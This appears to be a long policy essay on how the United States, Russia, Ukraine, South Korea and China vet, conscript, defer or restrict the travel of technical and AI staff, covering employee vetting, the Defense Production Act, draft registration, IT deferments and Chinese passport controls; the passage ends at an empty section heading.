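American law already contains a model for vetting employees by their foreign ties. Under an arms export rule for foreign companies that receive American military technology, an employee's nationality alone does not bar access. The company can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing contact with their agents. Just Security drew on this rule in proposing that AI labs match their screening to the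 job.

Vetting by ties is fairer than vetting by nationality only if the vetter gives more weight to conduct than to family. An engineer can declare an outside job or stop consulting for a Chinese firm, but she cannot change where her parents live. A vetter who rejects everyone with close relatives in China will reject almost every Chinese citizen, along with many Chinese-born Americans whom a nationality rule would have let through.

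Restricting access is the better place to start, because it protects against an American thief as well as a Chinese one and requires few guesses about loyalty. It would have been more useful against Ding than either of the other methods. A nationality check would have flagged him along with many honest colleagues, and he could have lied on a questionnaire about his ties. A limit or an alarm on copying would have worked whatever he said. Labs would still need to examine the ties of the few people who can move weights or disable safeguards, and to repeat the check, since Ding began his talks with Chinese companies three years after Google hired him.

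### From an offer to a condition of employment

The word "willing" in Trump's memorandum applies to companies. A lab can accept the government's help with vetting and then require its staff to take part, and an employee who objects may have to accept the check or lose her job.

This happened at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA and which Qian helped found. Many of its scientists did unclassified work and had never had a government background check. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a common identity standard for federal employees and contractors, and NASA later wrote background checks into its contract with Caltech. In 2007 the laboratory told its staff that anyone who did not complete the background check process by October would lose access to the site and face dismissal. Twenty-eight employees sued, objecting to questions about drug treatment, among other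 things. The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), finding the questions reasonable for an employer to ask.

An AI lab could reach the same point in similar stages. It might first ask for government checks only on the team that handles its model weights. Then an agency could write the same checks into a contract, or the Commerce Department could make them a condition of letting foreign staff use a controlled model. Once most large labs had agreed to the checks, an engineer who objected would have few other places to work. In the memorandum, Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Refusing to help with vetting is not among the grounds he gave, but a lab that depends on government business might still be reluctant to refuse.

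### Who sees the result, and who can appeal

*Just Security* suggests that the government keep any sensitive intelligence to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources and spare the lab from storing damaging information about its staff. But if an agency advised a lab to keep a Chinese engineer away from its model weights, neither she nor her manager would know whether the reason was an undeclared job, an uncle in the army, or confusion with someone of the same name.

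She would have fewer rights than someone losing a security clearance, who can usually get written reasons and appeal to a panel. The memorandum provides for no appeal, and its final section rules out any new right that she could enforce in court. If she sued the government, its lawyers could answer that the agency had only given advice and the lab had made the decision. Her best precedent might be *Greene v. McElroy*, in which the Supreme Court held that the government needed explicit authority to revoke an engineer's clearance on the word of informants he never saw. The memorandum's single phrase about assisting with vetting hardly amounts to explicit authority.

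She could also sue the lab. Federal law forbids large employers from discriminating by national origin, but it makes an exception for workers who do not meet a national security requirement under a statute or executive order. A lab that acted on voluntary advice might not qualify for the exception, so its lawyers could prefer that the government make vetting compulsory. The immigration act's ban on discrimination by citizenship covers citizens, refugees and most permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas.

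Before a program starts, a lab could insist that the agency explain any rejection as fully as secrecy allows, that someone outside the original investigation review it, and that rejected employees move to other work at the same pay. The lab should also ask who will receive the agency's findings, because nothing in the memorandum stops an agency from passing them to immigration officials. An engineer who agreed to a check to stay on her project could find that it had affected her green card.

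## Conscription and mobilization of technical staff in the United States

An engineer who objects to government vetting, or to her lab's military work, can resign. Under present law, the US government cannot make her stay or work for the government instead unless she already belongs to the military reserves, though Congress could give it that power. During the Second World War, the government drafted about ten million men, but it built the atomic bomb mainly with civilians who had joined the project voluntarily.

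### How the Manhattan Project found its staff

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the bomb project, first planned to make the scientists at Los Alamos officers. Oppenheimer was willing and took steps to join the Army. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he badly wanted to recruit, objected because they thought military rank would get in the way of scientific argument. In February 1943 Groves agreed to leave the laboratory under civilian management at least until the most dangerous work began, and the University of California became the scientists' employer. Bacher joined, but he told Oppenheimer to treat his acceptance as a resignation from the day the Army took over, which it never did.

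Oppenheimer recruited in person, traveling from university to university. Many physicists came because they feared a German bomb or because colleagues they admired had already agreed. They could also leave, as Joseph Rotblat did. A Polish physicist who had come with the British team, he went home in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program. Some of the most important recruits were foreigners, including Enrico Fermi and Emilio Segrè, Italians who worked on the bomb before they became American citizens in 1944.

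Conscription still shaped the choices of younger men. A 25-year-old physicist could stay in civilian work only if his draft board gave him an occupational deferment, which his employer often had to request without explaining what he did. When Selective Service, the agency that runs the draft, sharply cut deferments for men under 26 in 1944, the project risked losing many of its junior staff to the infantry.

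In May 1943 the Army created the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit for drafted men with scientific or mechanical training. Some came from Army training programs. Others were Manhattan Project employees who had lost their deferments and returned to similar work in uniform. By 1945 about 1,800 of them were at Los Alamos, where they lived in barracks and earned far less than the civilians they worked beside. Others worked in the company-run plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

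The physicist Richard Feynman supervised a group of these soldiers who ran calculating machines. At first the Army would not tell them what the calculations were for. Feynman remembered that they solved three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to explain the project to them. This is his account of his own group, which had also improved its methods, but he believed that knowing the purpose made most of the difference. The Army's authority to send these men to Los Alamos was not enough to make them inventive.

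Officials also used the draft to remove a scientist. Army security officers suspected Rossi Lomanitz, who worked on uranium separation at the Berkeley laboratory, of communist ties. In the summer of 1943, the laboratory chose him for a more senior post. Within days of being chosen, he learned that he was losing his deferment, and despite protests from Oppenheimer and others he spent the rest of the war as a soldier. A deferment gave the government leverage over a citizen much like its leverage over a foreigner on a temporary visa, since it could end his career by declining to renew a permission.

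President Roosevelt wanted to go further and direct civilians into war jobs. He asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but it did not pass one. He asked again a year later, after the German offensive in the Ardennes had raised fears of shortages. The House passed a bill that would have made men aged 18 to 45 take or keep essential work, with fines or prison for those who refused. The Senate preferred a weaker version and rejected the final compromise on April 3, 1945, by 46 votes to 29.

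Unions and business associations had opposed the idea. Unions compared it to forced labor for private profit, and employers did not want officials choosing their workers. Opponents pointed out that factories had met most of their targets with volunteers, and by April Germany was close to defeat. Britain had directed civilian workers since early in the war, which showed that a democracy could do it, but Congress was never convinced that the United States needed to.

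### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main law for directing private industry in an emergency. It allows the president to "require that performance under contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)" take priority when he considers this necessary for national defense. He can make a company accept an order and fill it before its other work, and a willful refusal is a crime. But the exception for contracts of employment means he cannot use this power on the agreement between a lab and its engineers. A self-employed consultant may be less protected, since her agreement with a client is arguably not a contract of employment.

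The government could still use the Defense Production Act to put the Pentagon's orders ahead of those of a lab's commercial customers, or to allocate computing capacity in a data center. The act also lets officials demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in 2023 to order companies to report on their largest AI training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

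In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic if it did not drop its two remaining restrictions on Claude by February 27. Amodei replied that calling the company a security risk contradicted calling its model indispensable. Hegseth blacklisted the company instead, and no court had to decide whether the act would have worked.

The government would have had a difficult case. The act clearly covers an order to deliver an existing product ahead of other customers. Hegseth wanted that product without the restrictions Anthropic had written into its contract and trained into the model. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a retrained Claude was a new product and that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government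 would have answered that a supplier cannot defeat an emergency law by writing its own exceptions, and it could have tried to change the regulations.

Even if the government had won, Anthropic would have had to assign engineers to retrain the model, and any of them could have resigned. A company whose staff resign has not willfully refused an order, although officials might suspect it of encouraging the resignations.

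The right to resign protects an engineer on an H-1B visa less, because she could lose her status within 60 days if her employer dismissed her for refusing the work. The government could therefore pressure her without ordering her to do anything, by combining a law that compels her employer with one that makes her right to stay depend on her job.

The government has also seized companies, but seizing a lab would not force its staff to keep working there. During the Second World War, Congress made it a crime to encourage a strike at a plant the government had seized, but expressly protected individuals who stopped working there. President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no authority to seize them.

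### Who is on the draft register

The duty to register for a possible draft extends beyond citizens and permanent residents to others, including refugees, asylum seekers and undocumented men, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Draft Registration Goes Automatic* (2026).

The U.S. Code's *Registration* section exempts men on temporary visas from draft registration only while they keep lawful status. If a 24-year-old engineer loses his H-1B job and stays in the country after his grace period, he has to register within 30 days. Women do not have to register.

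A man who deliberately fails to register for the draft can face up to five years in prison, but the lesser penalties matter more in practice. Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* notes that an immigrant who fails to register may be unable to become a citizen, and that others may be refused a security clearance. A permanent resident who did not register at 19 could be denied naturalization years later.

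Registration does not induct anyone into the military, and the president cannot start a draft alone. The draft law still authorizes the president to induct men whether or not the country is at war, but another section, the U.S. Code's *Repeals; appropriations; termination date* (2023), bars nearly all inductions after July 1, 1973. Congress could restart the draft with a short amendment because the rest of the law is still in place.

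An ordinary draft would reach few AI researchers, because most people who lead research at a frontier lab are too old to be called and many of the youngest researchers are on exempt visas. According to the Selective Service System's *Return to the Draft*, a lottery would first call men who turn 20 that year, then those aged 21 to 25, then 19- and 18-year-olds. The agency is supposed to deliver the first recruits within 193 days of the crisis and the change in the law. A student could usually postpone induction only until the end of the semester, or of the academic year if he was a senior.

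In December 2025 Congress ordered the Selective Service System to start registering men automatically in mid-December 2026, using other federal databases. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories already do this in some form, often when a man gets a driver's license. According to Roll Call, the agency must tell men that it has registered them and explain how exempt men, such as temporary visa holders, can get off the list. Foreign engineers have reason to check whether they are registered, because under the amended U.S. Code liability for service will depend on whether a man is registered, and no longer on whether he was required to register.

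Selective Service may miss its deadline. It sent proposed rules to the White House in March 2026 and withdrew them on July 23, as Hasbrouck (2026) reported in *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration*. Hasbrouck, who went to prison in the 1980s for organizing resistance to registration, suspects the White House wanted to avoid talk of a draft during an unpopular war with Iran. The agency had still published no details by November 27, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer from the anti-draft group COMD.

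In July the Selective Service System asked contractors for a computer simulation of a draft and admitted that it was relying on "outdated assumptions" and old data, according to Military Times' *Selective Service System wants to wargame the draft* (2026). A complete list of names would help the agency find 20-year-olds but would not show which of them could train a language model.

### A draft by skill

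The closest thing to a plan for drafting experts concerns health workers. In 1987 Congress told the Selective Service System to prepare for a compulsory call-up of doctors, nurses and other medical staff, according to medicaldraft.info. The agency's standby plan, the Health Care Personnel Delivery System, would work as follows:

1. Congress and the president approve the plan during a national emergency and pass a law to put it into effect.
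2. Men and women aged 20 to 45 in more than 60 health occupations register, from a pool of about 3.4 million people.
3. The agency selects a small share of them. An older version of the plan put the number at 36,000, according to California Healthline's *U.S. Selective Service Updates Contingency Plan for Draft of Health Care Workers*.
4. It defers people whose absence would seriously hurt their communities.
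5. The military gives the rest brief training and puts them to work in their own professions.

For decades, military planners have considered extending the idea to other skills. In a January 2026 exercise, the Selective Service System imagined a war that began with a blockade, apparently by China against Taiwan. According to documents obtained for Responsible Statecraft's *Selective Service war gaming a 'special skills' draft*, the first people called could include cybersecurity specialists, computer network technicians and robotics operators, along with welders, divers and longshoremen. AI researchers were not on the list, which seems designed to keep ships and airfields running.

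The case for drafting technical specialists is that a modern war could need a few thousand of them far more than another hundred thousand recruits. CNAS (2024), a Washington defense think tank, observed in a report on mobilization that military planners might prefer older conscripts with technical skills to the 20-year-olds the current plan would draft first.

Many people think it would be unfair to conscript someone for having learned a useful trade. In 2016, Congress asked a national commission to consider drafting people with medical, language, cyber and scientific skills, regardless of age or sex. The commission discussed and voted down the health-worker model. One member thought a separate skills draft would be politically harder to pass than one that affected all young men equally.

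The plan for health workers would also be hard to adapt to AI. Nurses and doctors have licenses, so officials can tell who is qualified. AI researchers have none, and a job title such as "member of technical staff" could belong to someone who designs new training methods or to someone who maintains the payroll software. The government would probably have to ask the labs whom to draft, and the labs would have a strong incentive to keep their best people from being drafted.

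Drafted doctors can work in a military hospital, but a drafted AI researcher needs the model she was working on and a great deal of computing power, which usually belong to her employer. The Army could keep her in the same job as a soldier, as it did with the drafted technicians at Los Alamos. Congress probably has the authority to draft her into the armed forces, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that conscription does not violate the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude. Its legal case for ordering a civilian to work for a private company would be weaker.

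Draftees could still ask for civilian service as conscientious objectors, but only if they opposed all war. An engineer willing to defend power stations against Chinese hackers but not to build autonomous weapons would not qualify.

If Congress kept the present exemption for temporary visa holders, a skills draft would miss many of the people it was meant to reach. Lawmakers could remove the exemption, but then an engineer from India or Canada might leave. Permanent residents have more to lose, since they can be barred from citizenship for life if they claim and receive an exemption from service because they are foreigners.

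### Volunteers in uniform and in reserve

So far the government has relied on volunteers. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. They joined a new unit called Detachment 201 and agreed to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year.

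Critics asked why executives whose companies sell or hope to sell to the military should advise it in uniform. The Army promised safeguards against conflicts of interest. The four men had also accepted that they could be ordered to active duty. After declaring a national emergency, the president can call up as many as a million reservists to active duty for up to two years, without their consent or their employers'. Existing law also lets him call up any engineer at a frontier lab who serves in the reserves or the National Guard.

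A larger civilian reserve may follow. In the June 2026 memorandum that offered labs help with vetting, Trump also told the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days. According to the White House, the reserve is to consist of "non-governmental AI talent" who help federal agencies as needed. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the members top experts. Neither document mentions compulsion or specifies who may join, what members would earn, how long they would serve or whether a lab could refuse to release them.

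The memorandum required the personnel office only to start work within 120 days, a deadline that passed on October 3. As of early December, the office does not appear to have announced any members or rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* warns that the reserve has no dedicated funding from Congress and no basis in statute, so the next president could easily drop it. The group, which lobbies on AI policy, wants Congress to create a permanent reserve of experts who already hold clearances.

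The Defense Production Act contains an old precedent for this idea. It lets the president train a reserve of private-sector executives to fill government posts in an emergency. The act also forbids him to prioritize employment contracts, so under the act he has to recruit experts as volunteers.

Recruiting outside experts voluntarily takes time. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the legal research institute LawAI, is the most detailed study of the problem. It examines how the government could bring in outside experts during a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent spreading across computer networks. Even the government's faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. A secret clearance usually takes several months more, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a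 year.

Suppose an AI agent began attacking hospital networks and the government wanted to borrow ten researchers from the lab that built it. One hiring route lets outside employers share the cost of lending staff, but it excludes for-profit companies. A second can bring in company employees as consultants but bars them from doing the regular work of agency staff. A third gives researchers more freedom but doesn't let the lab pay part of their salary, so they might have to take a large pay cut. Researchers who own shares in the lab could also break conflict-of-interest rules by working on a problem that affects its value. The lab would be dealing with the same emergency and might not want to lend anyone.

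Non-citizens face the hardest barrier. According to the study, the work will often require clearances that only citizens can get, which rules out a significant share of the AI experts in America. If three of the ten researchers were foreign citizens, the government would have to do without them or keep part of the response unclassified.

The study recommends a national reserve corps whose members would get their clearances in advance, train together and have their jobs protected while they served, much as military reservists do. This would remove most of the delay for citizens. Joining would still be voluntary, so a researcher who distrusted the administration could stay out.

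Other recruitment programs are also voluntary. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs the US Tech Force, which aims to bring early-career technologists into government. It also runs a Pentagon branch for software engineers, announced in OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. Earlier efforts were small. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

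### A government-led AI project

Some people expect or want the government to take over frontier AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running a frontier AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it could do so without nationalizing the labs outright, and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with large defense contractors. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

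In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AI as capable as humans across all fields. It proposed long-term contracts for AI and data center companies and the highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act. These measures would direct money and equipment but would not oblige researchers to take part.

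These proposals depend on researchers agreeing to come, but their supporters say little about what would happen if researchers refused. A government project could pay well and offer more computing power than any company. It might also ask people to move, stop publishing, submit to continuous vetting and accept lifelong secrecy rules. Physicists accepted similar terms in 1943, during a declared war against an enemy they believed was building the same bomb. Researchers today can choose among several rival labs at home and abroad, and many disagree about whether a race to build more powerful AI is wise.

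The government might get around this by paying the labs to cooperate. If every frontier lab joined the project under contract, a researcher who disliked it would have nowhere comparable to work in the United States. She could still resign, but the project would be a monopsony, the only buyer in the market, so it could set terms that she would have refused from one lab among many.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), mainly because China would notice it and might sabotage it or start its own. Staffing is another problem. Groves could put Fermi to work on the original Manhattan Project before he was a citizen, but today's clearance rules would exclude most foreign researchers from a classified project. The government could make exceptions, move people quickly to citizenship or keep much of the research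 unclassified, but each would weaken the secrecy that is one of the main reasons for such a project.

The existing federal program closest to these proposals is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science through the Energy Department's national laboratories. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In the June memorandum he told the energy secretary to use it for national security work as well, including through partnerships with private companies. The companies provide models and computing under voluntary agreements and still employ their own researchers.

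## Draft deferments and passport controls in Russia, Ukraine, South Korea and China

In Russia, Ukraine and South Korea, a man who leaves an approved employer can lose his protection from military service. An American engineer outside the reserves can quit her job without risking a call-up. China reportedly requires some of its AI researchers to get permission before they travel abroad, whoever employs them. These states are using their power over their own citizens, who are not subject to visa rules.

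### Russia's deferments for IT workers

Russia drafts young men for a year of service, and in wartime it can mobilize older men from the reserve. In 2022 the government made exceptions to both for information technology (IT) workers.

President Vladimir Putin ordered the draft deferment on March 2, 2022, within a week of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when programmers were already leaving the country in large numbers. A notice from a regional government, Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development's *The acceptance of applications for deferred service of IT specialists* (2024), gives the main conditions:

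- He must work normal hours under an employment contract with an IT company that the state has accredited.
- He must have a degree in a listed subject.
- He must have worked for accredited companies for at least 11 months of the year before the draft begins, unless he found the job within a year of graduating.

The original list had more than 60 subjects, including mathematics, applied computer science and robotics, according to The Insider (2022). A machine-learning researcher at an accredited company would usually qualify, but one at a university would not. However, a separate rule exempts men with a Russian postgraduate research degree from the ordinary draft.

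Employers had to submit their first lists of names by May 1, 2022. By 2024 a man could start the application himself on the government's online services portal, but his employer still had to confirm his details and send them to the digital ministry. The ministry passed them to the Defense Ministry, and a draft commission made the decision. Putin has also raised the age limit for the deferment from 27 to 30, as Acsour notes, so it now covers more of a researcher's early career.

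A programmer in Kazan could apparently move from one accredited company to another without losing his deferment, because months at any accredited company count toward the requirement. But he can miss only one month, so if he spent two months out of work or at an unaccredited startup, he would not have enough when the next draft began. He would also depend on his new employer to confirm him in time.

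### The exemption from mobilization

On September 21, 2022, Putin ordered a partial mobilization, which called up about 300,000 reservists. Two days later the Defense Ministry announced that it would exempt certain staff of accredited IT companies, along with some employees of telecom operators, banks and news organizations. To qualify, an IT worker needed a relevant degree and a job developing or running software or information systems.

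This time the employee applied. The official instructions, reprinted in Buhgalteria.ru's *Инструкция по подаче заявления на предоставление отсрочки от мобилизации* (2022), required him to explain why his duties justified a deferment and attach a form filled in by his personnel department and signed electronically by the general director. A mismatch in the director's insurance number between two files, or a form saved in the wrong text encoding, could hold up the application, but he could correct the mistake and apply again. The digital ministry forwarded the applications to the General Staff, which made the final decision, according to WN Hub's *Acceptance of applications for deferral from mobilization for IT specialists* (2022).

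The exemption also had a weak legal basis at first. The lawyer Vikharev (2022), in *Statement of the Ministry of Defense on the call*, pointed out that the Defense Ministry had only announced a decision, and that a legally secure deferment required a presidential decree or a similar act. A local enlistment officer might therefore ignore the announcement. Vikharev advised all IT employees to carry certified copies of their contracts and diplomas, proof of their company's accreditation, and a signed statement from the company that they worked on IT systems.

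### How many left anyway

The Russian Association for Electronic Communications, an industry group, estimated that nearly 70,000 IT specialists left in February and March 2022. This figure is a poor measure of the deferment's effect, because most of them left before any company submitted a list. Many were women, or men too old for the draft.

Mobilization set off another wave of departures that autumn despite the exemption. In December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's workforce, were abroad and that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. These figures do not measure how many more would have left without the deferments. But many programmers evidently chose to leave in September rather than trust a two-day-old announcement, their director's signature and the General Staff.

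### What accreditation costs the company

The deferments gave companies a strong reason to keep their accreditation, which also brings tax breaks. The government can therefore attach conditions to accreditation that are unrelated to military service. The delret.ru bulletin *Правила ИТ-аккредитации изменятся* describes new duties to cooperate with universities, and restrictions that leave some companies with foreign owners unsure whether they can stay accredited from 2026.

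In April 2026 delret.ru's *Новости законодательства* (2026) reported that IT companies could lose accreditation for letting through traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which many Russians use to get around censorship. A company that refused to help block VPNs would then put its young engineers' draft deferments at risk. Its managers might be more willing to risk a fine than to risk losing a research team to the army.

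### Ukraine's reserved workers

Ukraine mobilizes men from the age of 25, but employers can ask the state to let some of them stay at work under a system Ukrainians call reservation. Unlike the Russian deferment, reservation covers most sectors of the economy and limits how many people an employer may protect.

An employer has to show that it is critical to the economy, public services or defense. It can qualify through the tax it pays, its foreign-currency earnings or its importance to its sector, among other criteria. It then submits the names of the employees it wants to keep. Under the rules the Cabinet adopted in late 2024, most critical employers could reserve up to half of their staff who were liable for service, while some defense producers could reserve all of them. Private companies generally had to pay each reserved worker at least two and a half times the minimum wage. A reservation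 lasted up to a year and ended if the worker left the job.

For technology companies, the usual route is Diia.City, a special tax and employment regime that the government opened in 2022. Member companies must pay fairly high average wages and earn most of their income from technology. Membership has counted toward critical status. Diia.City's official handbook for members, *Гайд для резидентів і тих, хто хоче ними стати*, has a chapter on reserving employees.

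Universities and research institutes apply to the education and science ministry, which decides whether they are critical (Ministry of Education and Science of Ukraine, 2026). Many of their scientists can also claim a deferment under the mobilization law itself, outside any quota, because they have a higher degree and work mainly at a university or institute. A researcher who leaves for a company loses this deferment, though the company may be able to reserve him.

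The quota gives managers more power than their Russian counterparts have, because a Russian company can list every employee who qualifies, so its engineers do not compete with each other for places. If an AI company has 40 engineers liable for service and may reserve half of them, it must choose which 20. An engineer who argues with his manager or asks for a raise may worry about losing his place when the list comes up for renewal. He can move to another critical employer, but that employer needs a free place for him, and he may be open to call-up until it has filed the paperwork.

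Ukraine has a far better reason than most governments to limit draft exemptions. It is defending itself against an invasion with too few soldiers, and each exemption adds to the burden on others. Without any exemptions, though, it would lose the people who keep its power grid and software running.

Employers cannot rely on the terms for long. EY's *IT Tax & Law Digest* (2026) lists changes in January to both reservation and the definition of a critical enterprise, and the Cabinet issued another resolution on reservation on May 30. A company that wants to keep its engineers must keep satisfying whichever ministry decides its status. An engineer who loses his reservation usually cannot avoid the army by going abroad. Ukraine has let men aged 18 to 22 leave since August 2025, but it still bars most older men of military age from leaving.

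### South Korea's research service

South Korea created its system in peacetime to build up science and industry. Nearly all able-bodied men must serve, normally for 18 months if they join the Army. Since the 1970s the government has let a limited number of scientists and engineers do research instead. They serve for 36 months, after a few weeks of basic military training, and receive an ordinary salary or a student stipend rather than a soldier's pay.

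A man with a master's degree or higher can serve by working at a company laboratory or research institute approved by the Military Manpower Administration, South Korea's conscription agency. A man studying for a doctorate in science or engineering can serve at his university. Under a reform the government announced in 2019, newer doctoral entrants spend the last of their three years of service at a company or institute after finishing the degree.

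The South Korean government long provided 2,500 exemptions a year, 1,000 for doctoral students and 1,500 for people at companies and institutes. In 2019 it decided to cut the second group to 1,200 by 2026, because the number of young men is falling and the armed forces need recruits. But during the 2025 presidential campaign, Lee Jae-myung promised to expand the exemptions for AI specialists so that they could continue their research. Each additional exemption would remove someone from a shrinking pool of conscripts, unless it went to a person unfit for active duty.

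The agency must approve a company before it can take these researchers, and decides how many the company gets each year. For a small AI company that cannot match the pay at Samsung or Google, the scheme can supply engineers who would otherwise never apply. These engineers have good reason to stay for three years.

### Resigning halfway

Suppose a 27-year-old with a master's degree in machine learning is doing his alternative military service at a startup in Seoul. After 18 months, a larger company offers him twice his salary.

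He has just served long enough to request a transfer under the normal rules. Before that, he could have moved only for special reasons, such as the startup closing or failing to pay him. If the larger company has an approved laboratory and the agency allows the move, his 18 months of completed service still count and he works the other 18 there. His new manager then has much the same leverage over him as the old one had.

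If the offer comes from an unapproved company, he has to turn it down or leave the scheme. If he resigns and does not find another approved post in time, the agency will cancel his place and call him up. Resigning would not lengthen his service, because the Army's normal term is 18 months, the same as he still owes as a researcher, and the law allows officials to shorten it in recognition of the work he has done. But he would lose an engineer's salary and be away from AI research for up to 18 months.

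The employer's leverage over a researcher grows as his service nears its end. After six months he would still owe 30 months of research, so quitting for the Army would free him sooner. After 30 months, quitting would replace his last six months in an office with as much as 18 in the Army, less any credit for time served. An employer could therefore make unreasonable demands near the end with the least risk that he would quit.

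South Korean men aged 25 and over who have not completed their military service need permission from the Military Manpower Administration to go abroad, so a researcher cannot avoid service simply by taking a job in California. For a doctoral student, a dispute with his professor can be just as serious, because if he leaves the program he loses both his degree and his alternative service.

No study appears to have measured how much research service lowers these men's pay, reduces their job changes or exposes them to mistreatment. Comparing their salaries with those of other engineers would not isolate the effect on pay, since they are younger and may have chosen work they like over money. Limits on changing employer held down migrant workers' pay in the United Arab Emirates, but Korean researchers have much better prospects than those workers had and know the date their restrictions will end.

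### China: DeepSeek and the passports

The Chinese evidence is harder to assess because companies and officials have confirmed little of it. Reports of controls at AI companies began in early 2025, after DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released a model that rivaled the best American ones.

Osawa and Liu (2025) reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that company executives had barred some of the people who developed DeepSeek's models from traveling abroad freely. The article, published by The Information, relied on three unnamed people familiar with the company. Other press reports that spring said DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees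 they affected.

Chinese law forbids anyone to withhold another person's passport unlawfully, so a private company that kept one against its owner's will might be breaking the law. An employee might still hand over their passport to keep their job, or because they assumed the request came from the government. State-owned companies in China have long kept the passports of their senior executives.

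Around the same time, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, were advising leading AI figures not to visit the United States, though they did not ban such trips. According to *China warns AI executives over US travel*, GZERO Media's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, the officials feared that travelers might reveal information about China's progress or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips.

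### Travel approvals in 2026

The controls apparently became stricter in 2026. In March, Chinese authorities summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the AI startup Manus, to a meeting in Beijing. Manus had begun in China and moved to Singapore, where both men were based, and Meta had bought it for $2 billion. Officials questioned the founders about possible breaches of investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Financial Times* first reported the restrictions, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. In April, China blocked the sale.

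On May 26, two months after the Manus meeting, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* described a much wider practice. According to its unnamed sources, government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, but not necessarily to wait for permission. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment, and it was unclear how far down the ranks the requirement went.

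*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by September the controls had extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now needed approval even for short trips. The rule did not ban travel completely, and it may not apply to every restricted person's family. If the report is accurate, an executive would find it harder to settle his family in Singapore first and join them later on a business trip.

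### What the published rules allow

On July 31 China announced a regulation on leaving and entering the country, signed by Premier Li Qiang, that took effect on September 15. Sinocism published an English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit for this kind of ban, although it limits two others to between six months and three years.

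Article 6 requires the department to tell the person in writing why it has barred him and how he can challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily decide that this exception applies to an AI researcher, who might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analyzed the regulation for companies and their staff, stress that the technology ban requires a violation. In their reading, officials may not stop someone merely because he works in AI or for a particular company, and the regulation does not create a general system of travel approvals. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has also said the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers.

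That reading fits the text but gives researchers limited comfort, because Article 4 refers to "other regulations" as well as export controls and so could cover many kinds of breach. A 2012 law already lets central departments bar citizens from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security body, reads the new regulation more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), as a clear legal basis for bans like the one on the Manus founders. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only when cases appear (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

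The approvals that Bloomberg described must rest on the older security law, on unpublished instructions or on informal pressure that researchers dare not resist. The new regulation does not explain them, because officials were reportedly requiring them in May, before it existed, and were selecting people for their importance, not for wrongdoing.

Companies may also tighten their own controls without an order. Song and Guan advise them to treat business travel as an export-control issue and to set pre-departure checks according to each employee's work. They advise particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, and suggest that even a conversation abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology. That advice alone might lead a cautious company to keep a researcher from attending a conference in Vancouver.

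### Through the employer or directly

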